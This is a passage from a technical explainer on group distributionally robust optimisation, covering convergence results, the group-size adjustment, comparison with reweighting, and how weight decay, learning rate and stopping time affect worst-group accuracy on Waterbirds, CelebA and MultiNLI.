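Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) improved the convex result in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. When most of the weight is on one group, sampling all groups equally uses many steps on examples that have little weight. They instead sample each group in proportion to its current weight. Their bound is of order √(m(log m)/T), which is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of about √m. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

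Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the proof of that bound. The losses that determine the group weights depend on the algorithm's earlier choices, and the proof did not handle this correctly. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* gives a bound of the same order for a modified algorithm. With m groups, the modified algorithm needs on the order of m(log m)/ε² examples to reach an error of ε, compared with m²(log m)/ε² for the 2019 algorithm. This reduces the number of examples by a factor of m, which is modest for the four groups of Waterbirds and large for 64 groups.

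*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of examples per step to vary between one and m without losing the near-optimal rate. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) shows that fewer examples are enough when only a few groups are candidates for the worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an algorithm from Soma and colleagues to train language models, with difficulty levels as the groups.

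Theory for non-convex models has advanced much less. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for learning a single artificial neuron when the labels may contain arbitrary errors and the group proportions may change. The learned neuron is guaranteed to differ from the best one by at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small term. This guarantee requires strong assumptions about the inputs, and a single neuron is far simpler than a ResNet50.

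### Allowing for the size of each group

The objective counts a training loss of 0.2 the same in every group, even though a model usually does worse on new data from a small group. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest.

They therefore added an allowance to each group's training loss and minimised the largest total:

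max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g },

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Suppose that their training losses are 0.15 and 0.30. Without the adjustment, landbirds on land are the worse group. With it the totals are 0.42 and 0.33, so training concentrates on waterbirds on land until their loss is about 0.23 below the other group's.

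The adjustment does not depend on the parameters, so it leaves the gradient of each group's loss unchanged and affects only the groups' weights. In ERM it would have no effect, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

| Dataset | Worst group, no adjustment | Worst group, adjusted | Average, no adjustment | Average, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
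| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

On Waterbirds, the adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors but lowered average accuracy by about three points. The CelebA gain of 1.1 points is too small to count as evidence. If blond men are the worst group in both models, it amounts to two of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI because strong weight decay had not helped there.

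The formula is a heuristic. Many theoretical upper bounds on the generalisation gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the actual gaps need not do so. The formula implies that the gap for the smallest Waterbirds group should be about 8 times the gap for the largest, but the measured accuracy gap was about 15 times as large. This comparison is rough because the adjustment applies to losses, not accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole-number values of C from 0 to 5 and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, C = 2 was best, while C = 4 improved results for the small groups but worsened them for the large ones.

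### When one group is harder than the others

A group may also have a high loss because its examples are difficult for any model. Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose pictures come from a bad camera. Its loss stays high under any model, so group DRO concentrates on it and accepts large losses on other groups for tiny gains on this one. In Oren and colleagues' work on text, news was harder to predict than restaurant reviews, and without a correction their models concentrated almost entirely on news.

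They corrected for this by subtracting from each topic's loss an estimate of the best loss achievable on it. Słowik and Bottou recommend a general version, subtracting a constant r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum. The adjustment for group size has the same form, with r_g = −C/√n_g. To choose the constants, they suggest training a separate model on each group and using the loss it reaches as r_g. If a group's own model is unacceptably bad, they advise finding out why before using DRO, because no single model for all the groups can do better on that group.

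This advice suits groups in which every label occurs, such as hospitals or dialects, but not groups defined by label and attribute. Every example in "waterbirds on land" has the same label, so a model trained on that group alone could reach a loss of almost zero by always answering "waterbird", however hard the photographs were to classify.

Another remedy is to minimise the average loss of the k worst groups instead of the loss of the single worst. Soma et al. and Zhang et al. both give algorithms for this. A single group that the model cannot learn to predict well then has less influence, but the guarantee is weaker, because the average can be low even when one group's loss is high.

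### Could fixed weights do the same?

Reweighting is a simpler way to help a small group. The user gives each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its share of the training data, and minimises the weighted average loss. Sampling all groups at the same rate has the same aim. Group DRO also trains on a weighted average at each step, so the right fixed weights might make it unnecessary.

For convex losses, such weights exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a model with the lowest possible worst-group loss also minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups. In the game, the weights are the mixture at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice.

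The equivalence can fail when the loss is not convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, where the best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Suppose both points have a loss of 0.6 at the compromise, and two other settings of the parameter each give a loss of 0 on one point and 1 on the other. The weighted average loss is then 0.6 at the compromise for any weights, but at most 0.5 at the better of the other two settings. Minimising any weighted average therefore gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

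This example gives only limited support for using group DRO in practice. Słowik and Bottou proved that a local optimum of the group DRO problem is always a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the loss on some mixture. In this example, the optimum is a stationary point but not a minimum. They argue that large networks rarely meet this situation, and that algorithms like the one above would fail to find such a solution anyway. They conclude that running an efficient DRO algorithm does not differ substantially in practice from minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture.

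Choosing the mixture is still difficult because the right weights depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Weighting groups by inverse frequency is a guess that ignores how difficult each group is, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training. Like group DRO, reweighting does little once the network fits every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods using the same choices of weight decay and stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Their reweighting baseline sampled every group equally often. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard error for the worst group in brackets.

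| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Reweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Reweighting, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM, with 88% on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. Group DRO's remaining advantage over reweighting is 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2 and 1.5 standard errors respectively if the errors are independent. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

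Sagawa and colleagues also tuned group DRO's adjustment for group size on these two datasets, which gave it an extra advantage over reweighting. Without the adjustment, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with strong weight decay and 86.0% with early stopping, both below the 88.0% for reweighting. The unadjusted runs had less tuning, so the comparison is not exact, but the adjustment may explain all of group DRO's advantage over reweighting on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the unadjusted results were 86.7% and 88.3% respectively, still above reweighting.

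MultiNLI is the strongest case for group DRO. Group DRO beat reweighting there by 12.9 points, about six standard errors, without any adjustment for group size. Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sampling the groups equally draws each entailment pair with a negation word about 44 times as often as each entailment pair without one, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Reweighting keeps its weights fixed, whereas group DRO can lower a group's weight once that group's loss falls below the others'.

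## Setting weight decay and stopping time

Sagawa and colleagues tested how much group DRO depends on regularisation by training ERM and group DRO models in three ways: with standard regularisation until the network fitted the data, with a much stronger L2 penalty, and with early stopping. The table gives their settings.

| Regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | λ = 0.0001, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | λ = 0.0001, learning rate 0.0001, 50 epochs | No penalty, learning rate 0.00002, 20 epochs |
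| Strong penalty | λ = 1.0, learning rate 0.00001 | λ = 0.1, learning rate 0.00001 | Seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10 |
| Early stopping | Standard settings, 1 epoch | Standard settings, 1 epoch | Standard settings, 3 epochs |

Sagawa and colleagues trained the image models, which were pretrained ResNet50s, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum 0.9, a fixed learning rate and batches of 128 images. They trained the BERT models using AdamW, with batches of 32 and a learning rate that fell steadily. In the standard runs, they tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO, so this tuning did not favour group DRO.

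### Results in the three regimes

Worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
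| | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy in the same runs changed much less.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
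| | CelebA | 100.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 97.6% | 95.7% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2% | 93.8% | 80.1% | 93.2% |
| | CelebA | 91.3% | 94.6% | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 91.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 81.4% |

CelebA gives the clearest evidence for combining group DRO with strong weight decay. At standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% for group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ERM.

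On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. A strongly penalised network cannot fit every training example, and ERM gets the rare ones wrong because they add so little to the average loss. The training accuracy of 35.7% is 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and the 7.1% after one epoch is four of them. Group DRO under the same penalty kept every group's training accuracy at 97.5% or above.

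On CelebA, the strong penalty raised ERM's average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%, but worst-group accuracy stayed at about 40%. Someone tuning ERM by average accuracy could easily miss this lack of improvement.

The penalty also narrowed the gap between worst-group training and test accuracy for group DRO, from 59 points to 7 on CelebA and from 23 to 13 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds network must still have classified every training example in the rare group correctly, because that group's test accuracy was 84.6% and its accuracy gap was 15.4 points. A strong penalty can therefore help even when the network fits all the rare training examples.

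Early stopping and the strong penalty did about equally well on the worst group. Early stopping was ahead by 1.4 points on Waterbirds (about nine test photographs) and 1.6 points on CelebA (about three). But with early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 4.1 points lower than standard ERM's on Waterbirds and 3.0 points lower on CelebA. With the penalty, it was only 0.7 and 1.3 points lower.

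In the one-epoch runs, average accuracy was higher on the test images than on the training images, by 13 points for group DRO on Waterbirds. This is probably because the training figure is a running average, collected while the network was still learning. If so, it can't be used to measure a generalisation gap.

### Two results that do not fit the rule

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement at standard settings, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but not of Waterbirds. There, group DRO scored 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both fitted every training image. The worst group has 642 test images, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.5 points, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. Strong weight decay then added 7.7 points, so about two thirds of the total improvement from 60.0% to 84.6% came without unusual regularisation.

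They do not explain this gain. Group DRO may shift weight to the rare group early in training, before the losses vanish, and the network may keep some of what it learned then. Part of the gain could also come from variation between training runs, which the results do not measure. Either way, a network that fits its training data perfectly can still benefit from group DRO, so the standard setting is worth including when tuning.

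On MultiNLI, none of the seven penalty strengths improved on BERT's default of no penalty, and some lowered worst-group accuracy. Early stopping did help. Training for three epochs instead of 20 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. But three epochs is the length that BERT's developers recommend, and people usually fine-tune such models briefly because average accuracy levels off quickly. Ordinary BERT fine-tuning therefore already provides the regularisation that group DRO needed here.

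Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) extended the result to reweighting in a follow-up on the image datasets, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained models of different sizes with more weight on the small groups. A stronger L2 penalty lowered worst-group error in the overparameterised models but raised average error. It barely changed either error in models too small to fit all the training data, which suggests that the penalty and a smaller model have partly the same effect. Models trained with ERM had high worst-group error at every size. The penalty therefore seems to help when the objective already favours the rare groups, whether through group DRO or fixed weights.

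### Weight decay, learning rate and optimiser

The strong-penalty runs differed from the standard runs in learning rate as well as λ, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty. The update rule shows how the two interact. Adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss L adds 2λθ to its gradient, so a step of SGD without momentum becomes

θ ← (1 − 2ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate. Each step shrinks every weight by a fraction proportional to ηλ. Some libraries, including PyTorch, leave out the factor of 2, so the same λ can mean a penalty half as strong.

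In a convex problem, λ determines which weights a sufficiently long run would converge to, and ηλ determines how fast the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Both matter because training stops before the weights converge in most networks.

| Run | Learning rate η | λ | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 0.00001 |
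| CelebA, standard | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

On Waterbirds, the weight decay λ increased by a factor of 10,000, but the shrinkage per step increased by a factor of only 100. On CelebA, λ increased by a factor of 1,000 and the shrinkage per step again by a factor of 100.

An epoch on Waterbirds has 38 batches, and momentum of 0.9 makes the cumulative effect of each step about ten times larger. Under PyTorch's weight decay convention, and ignoring the effect of the data on the weights, 300 epochs would shrink the weights by roughly 1% at the standard setting and roughly two thirds at the strong setting. The standard penalty is therefore almost negligible, which helps to explain why the network could fit all the training data.

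The lower learning rate also limits how far the network can move. If the strong-penalty run on Waterbirds also lasted 300 epochs, it would move the network about as far as three epochs at the standard rate. On CelebA, 50 epochs at a tenth of the rate would correspond to five. Part of the strong-penalty runs' success may therefore come from an effect like early stopping. A run with the standard penalty and the reduced learning rate would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

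#### Batch normalisation

Sagawa and colleagues changed the learning rate for a practical reason. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread across each batch. Halving all the weights of such a layer halves its outputs, but the rescaling cancels the change, so the network's predictions stay the same. The weight decay penalty on these weights therefore does not directly limit what the network can compute.

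Strong weight decay changes how the network trains. In layers followed by normalisation, halving the weights doubles their gradient, so a step with the same learning rate is four times as large relative to the weights. Training can therefore become unstable as the penalty shrinks the weights. The experiments used the highest learning rate that still gave stable training for each penalty strength λ. The final linear layer has no normalisation after it, so the penalty there limits the predictions directly.

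#### L2 penalties and decoupled decay

Adam, another common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through the same division, and weights with large gradients shrink less than others. AdamW keeps the shrinkage separate:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η × (Adam's step without the penalty).

Decoupled weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction. It is equivalent to an L2 penalty for SGD without momentum, after adjusting λ for the factor of 2 from differentiating the squared norm. The two are not equivalent for Adam, so a value of λ that works with one may not work with the other.

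The range of weight decay searched on MultiNLI was probably wide enough. If AdamW applied the decay in this way and each run lasted 20 epochs, the smallest of the seven values would shrink the weights by about 1% and the largest would shrink them almost to zero. The result is more likely due to decay pulling the weights towards zero and away from the pretrained values that make BERT useful, although the experiment did not test this.

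### A sweep with frozen features

In a more recent experiment, the effect of weight decay depended strongly on the learning rate. Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, propose augmenting training data with the help of a vision-language model. To compare this approach with existing methods, including group DRO, they trained each one with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay.

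Feng and colleagues' set-up differs from the 2019 experiment in almost every respect. A frozen pretrained network turned each image into seven vectors, roughly one per object or region, and they trained only a small predictor on top. The predictor had one hidden layer of 64 units, or about 115,000 adjustable weights for a two-class task, compared with more than 20 million in a ResNet50. They used Adam and stopped training after 200 epochs without improvement on the validation data. The training groups came from attribute labels generated by Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model.

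The results are averages over four datasets. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) have groups defined by label and attribute. The fourth, NICO++, has 60 classes of object photographed in different surroundings, and its test groups are surroundings absent from training. The average therefore mixes known groups with new ones. These are the group DRO results that the paper gives in its text:

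| Learning rate | Worst-group accuracy, no decay | Worst-group accuracy, decay 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.4% | 58.2% | +4.8 |
| 0.001 | 58.3% | 49.3% | −9.0 |

The same weight decay helped at the lower learning rate but did considerable harm at the higher one, possibly because decay of 0.1 acts about ten times as fast when the learning rate is ten times as high. Someone who tested only one of these rates could have concluded either that decay helps or that it harms. Raising the learning rate without decay gained 4.9 points, as much as adding decay at the lower rate.

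The loss is better established than the gain. At the default setting, group DRO's result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs. If the other settings vary as much, the standard error of each change is about 2.3 points, so the gain is about two standard errors and the loss nearly four. Group DRO's results on individual datasets varied more, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, so a sweep on one of these with three runs per setting could not reliably detect a difference of a few points.

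This sweep does not refute the 2019 result, because its features were frozen and its small predictor had far less capacity to memorise. It is more relevant to last-layer retraining, which also keeps the features fixed. One such method did worse with weight decay of 0.1 at all three learning rates.

Feng and colleagues also tested how errors in the attribute labels affect group DRO, using the default learning rate and no decay.

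| Attribute labels with added errors | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| 20% | 50.9% | 73.1% |
| 30% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| 40% | 43.5% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 44.1% | 71.2% |

Training without attribute labels, but with equal weight on each class, gave 47.8%. Group DRO had therefore lost its advantage once 30% of the labels were wrong. Errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, as much as weight decay raised it at the lower learning rate. Checking a sample of the labels may therefore help as much as another round of tuning. Labels from vision-language models were good enough here. Qwen3-VL's labels gave 53.4%, below the result with correct labels, and MiniCPM-V4.5's gave 58.2%, above it.

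### Why studies disagree about weight decay

Some studies find that weight decay has little effect. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared methods for reducing differences between social groups on seven image datasets, tuning each method extensively. For ERM, the choice of optimiser and the use of pretrained weights had clear effects, while weight decay, batch size and network depth had weaker or inconsistent ones. They advise spending the tuning budget on the optimiser and its learning rate.

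Their benchmark is limited evidence about strong decay for three reasons. The largest weight decay it tried was 0.01, a hundredth of the value Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds and a tenth of their value on CelebA. Its study of training choices covered ERM, and the 2019 results also give no reason to expect strong decay to help ERM. Finally, it defines groups by the attribute alone, so on Waterbirds it compares accuracy on land and water backgrounds, with both kinds of bird pooled in each.

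That last choice hides how heavily the networks still depended on the background. Tuned ERM scored 84.2% on the worse background, and group DRO scored 84.5%. Another of the benchmark's measures, which compares accuracy on each kind of bird across the two backgrounds, implies an average difference of about 33 points for both methods. Group DRO had barely reduced the dependence, which could be due to weak decay, the choice of groups, or both.

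If group DRO and ERM are trained with different optimisers, the optimisers could cause a difference in accuracy that has nothing to do with the objective. ERM's accuracy on the worse Waterbirds background ranged from 83.7% with SGD to 87.1% with Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, the range was less than a percentage point.

#### Which part of the network the penalty affects

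"Weight decay" can also mean a penalty on only part of the network. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained with ERM and applied a stronger L2 penalty to the final linear layer alone. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.0% without the stronger penalty, and 44.8% on CelebA, compared with 45.0%. The Waterbirds gain contrasts with the 2019 experiment, where a strong penalty on the network cut ERM's worst-group accuracy by almost 40 points.

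The studies differ in more than the choice of layers. Wen and colleagues stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which protects ERM from the kind of collapse Sagawa and colleagues saw. They also took the ERM baseline from earlier publications, so some of the nine-point gain may come from differences in training. Average accuracy appears to fall from 97.1% to 89.7%, but the two averages may weight the test images differently. Wen and colleagues left out CivilComments because stronger decay can harm BERT, which is consistent with the MultiNLI result.

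Their own method penalises the features in the last hidden layer instead of the weights. It adds two terms to the loss: the nuclear norm of the feature matrix, which favours fewer independent features, and the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which keeps correlated features from dropping out. Combined with group DRO, it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with a published 86.3% for group DRO alone. The gains on Waterbirds (86.7% to 88.8%) and CivilComments (69.4% to 70.5%) were smaller, and average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 89.6% to 79.0%.

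#### Effects that differ between classes

Strengthening a penalty can raise accuracy on the smaller class and lower it on the larger one. When Wen and colleagues strengthened either of their two penalties on CelebA, accuracy rose for blond men and blond women and fell for people with other hair colours. The pattern reversed when they removed most of the non-blond photographs, which made the non-blond groups the rare ones.

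Most blond people in CelebA are women, so gender is not misleading for blond women. Their gain suggests that the penalty was correcting the class imbalance as well as, or instead of, reducing the network's use of gender. Higher worst-group accuracy could come from either effect. Comparing blond men with blond women is more informative, because they share a class and differ only in the misleading attribute.

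Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, object more generally that strong weight penalties make useful features harder to learn, because a penalty on the parameters does not distinguish them from misleading ones. They prefer to have people mark the irrelevant parts of each input and to penalise the model's sensitivity to those parts. Their argument is consistent with the loss of average accuracy in the 2020 follow-up, but group DRO's results under strong penalties show that the harm to useful features does not always outweigh the benefit.

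### A tuning procedure

A value of λ that works in one project may not work in another, so λ has to be tuned for each project, together with the learning rate. The steps below are ordered so that those needing less compute come first.

1. Choose the optimiser, and record whether it uses an L2 penalty or decoupled decay and which layers the decay affects. Without these details, nobody else can interpret the value of λ.
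2. Train ERM and group DRO at the usual settings until they fit the training data. Log the training loss, training accuracy and validation accuracy of every group, together with group DRO's weights.
3. Look for a good stopping time in these runs before trying stronger decay. One long run with saved checkpoints covers many stopping times, and early stopping helped group DRO on all three of the 2019 datasets. On a dataset as small as Waterbirds, save several checkpoints per epoch, since one epoch is only 38 steps.
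4. Increase λ in steps of a factor of ten. For an image network trained with SGD, the range should reach at least 0.1 and preferably 1.0. At each λ, find the highest learning rate that trains stably, and try a lower one as well.
5. Run the standard λ at the reduced learning rates too. If this does as well as the strong penalty, the benefit came from slower training.
6. Give ERM and reweighting the same search, and repeat the best few settings with several random seeds.

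Weight decay and stopping time should be chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, but this measure is unreliable when the rare group has few validation examples. The training records help to narrow the range of settings first.

| What the group DRO run looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every group has a training loss near zero, the group weights have stopped changing, and the worst group does much worse on validation data | Too little decay or too many epochs |
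| The worst group's training accuracy is high but not perfect, and its validation accuracy is only a few points lower | A reasonable setting |
| The worst group's training and validation accuracies are both low and close together | Too much decay or too few epochs |
| The training loss jumps or diverges after an increase in λ | A learning rate that is too high for that λ |

The standard and strong-penalty runs of group DRO on CelebA show what changes when decay goes from too little to a reasonable amount. These signs are only guides because, as the Waterbirds runs showed, group DRO can help even when the network fits every training image, and the best amount of decay may still leave the smallest group at 100% training accuracy.

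If ERM's worst-group training accuracy falls sharply at the same λ while its average stays high, the penalty is strong enough that the model can no longer fit all groups well at once. That is a reason to test group DRO at that λ and not to deploy the ERM model.

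## Why strong regularisation might work, and what has been proved

In the 2019 experiments, group DRO usually needed a strong penalty or early stopping, but the results do not explain why. Research on fixed importance weights offers part of the explanation. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. This effect faded over 1,000 epochs, until the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

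The importance weights lost their effect slowly, long after the networks reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the models trained with the most uneven weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, far longer than people usually fine-tune BERT. Early stopping therefore preserves some of the weights' effect.

An L2 penalty of 0.001 also restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton called the penalty "(seemingly) the wrong abstraction" for controlling the effect of class weights. People usually give a class ten times the weight because of how common it will be in use, but how much of that weight takes effect depends on the penalty strength λ, which has no obvious connection with class proportions. Byrd and Lipton asked whether there is a principled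 way to choose the penalty or the stopping time. Users of group DRO still have to choose both by trial and error.

In a residual network with batch normalisation, the importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but without batch normalisation the effect faded as before. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism. The ResNet50 in the 2019 experiments also uses batch normalisation, which may help to explain why group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds at standard settings. It can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO showed no such gain on CelebA with the same architecture.

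### Why the weights stop mattering

The usual classification loss explains much of the fading. Let z be the score that a two-class model gives to the correct label, so that z is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large. Giving the example a weight w changes this to

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

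A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the score. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores. The 5.5 shift is large when typical scores are around 5, but becomes negligible as they grow to around 500.

This has been proved for linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that, if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on this kind of loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason why weights cannot change this classifier. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies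 do not move the boundary.

A penalty on large weights stops the scores from growing without limit, so the shift of ln w still matters. Byrd and Lipton predicted from this theory that dropout, which does not penalise large weights, would behave differently from an L2 penalty.

### Group DRO after long training

Group DRO changes its group weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights does not cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step. These methods include ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO.

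The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. The model predicts θ·xᵢ for input xᵢ, the target is yᵢ, and the inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

1. Each training step is θ ← θ − η Σᵢ qᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. It moves θ by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights qᵢ affect how much of each input goes into the sum, but they cannot add a new direction.
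2. The total movement from the starting point is therefore always a combination of the n training inputs.
3. Exactly one such combination fits all n targets. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to it, whatever the weights were.

ERM and group DRO therefore reach the same model if they start at the same point and both fit the data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

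They proved a similar result for very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model during training, because each parameter has to move only slightly from its starting value. On any test input of bounded size, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero as the width grows. The proof assumes that the example weights converge to positive values, as group DRO's did in the digit experiment.

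#### How strong the penalty has to be

Adding an L2 penalty can make the final model depend on the weights given to training examples. But Zhai and colleagues also proved that a penalty too small to raise the training loss has little effect. If a very wide regularised network ends with an average training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε.

An example with two training inputs shows why. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, each has length 1, both have target 1, and training starts from θ = 0. The model minimises

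½q₁(θ·x₁ − 1)² + ½q₂(θ·x₂ − 1)² + ½μ‖θ‖²,

where μ is the strength of the penalty. Because the inputs are perpendicular, the two predictions don't interact. Setting the derivative for input i to zero gives qᵢ(pᵢ − 1) + μpᵢ = 0, where pᵢ is its prediction, so pᵢ = qᵢ/(qᵢ + μ).

| Penalty μ | Weights q | Prediction for x₁ | Prediction for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
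| 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With the weak penalty, the model fits both targets almost perfectly, so the weights hardly matter. The strong penalty prevents it from fitting both this closely, and the weights then determine which one it fits better. If x₁ stands for a common group and x₂ for a rare one, the uneven weights correspond to ERM and the equal weights to reweighting. Equal weights are also best for the worst group here, reducing the largest error from 0.50 to 0.17.

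The example also suggests why no single value of μ suits every dataset. If an input has length s instead of 1, its prediction becomes qs²/(qs² + μ), so the same penalty has less effect on a model with larger features.

The bound of order √ε restricts the fit to rare groups only weakly, because ε is an average over all the examples. Suppose a network with squared loss fitted every Waterbirds training image perfectly except the 56 waterbirds on land, where every prediction was off by 1. Its average training loss would be 56 × 0.5/4,795, or about 0.006. A penalty could therefore change how well the model fits a rare group while barely changing the average loss, and the constant in the bound has to be large enough to allow for this.

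This may be why strong weight decay reduced training accuracy so little in the 2019 experiments. Zhai and colleagues say that the theory accounts for good worst-group results accompanied by a significant drop in training accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO's average training accuracy was still 99.1% under the strong penalty. This is consistent with their theorem, which concerns loss rather than accuracy. For example, a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.7 has perfect training accuracy but a cross-entropy loss of 0.36.

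#### The weaker result for classification

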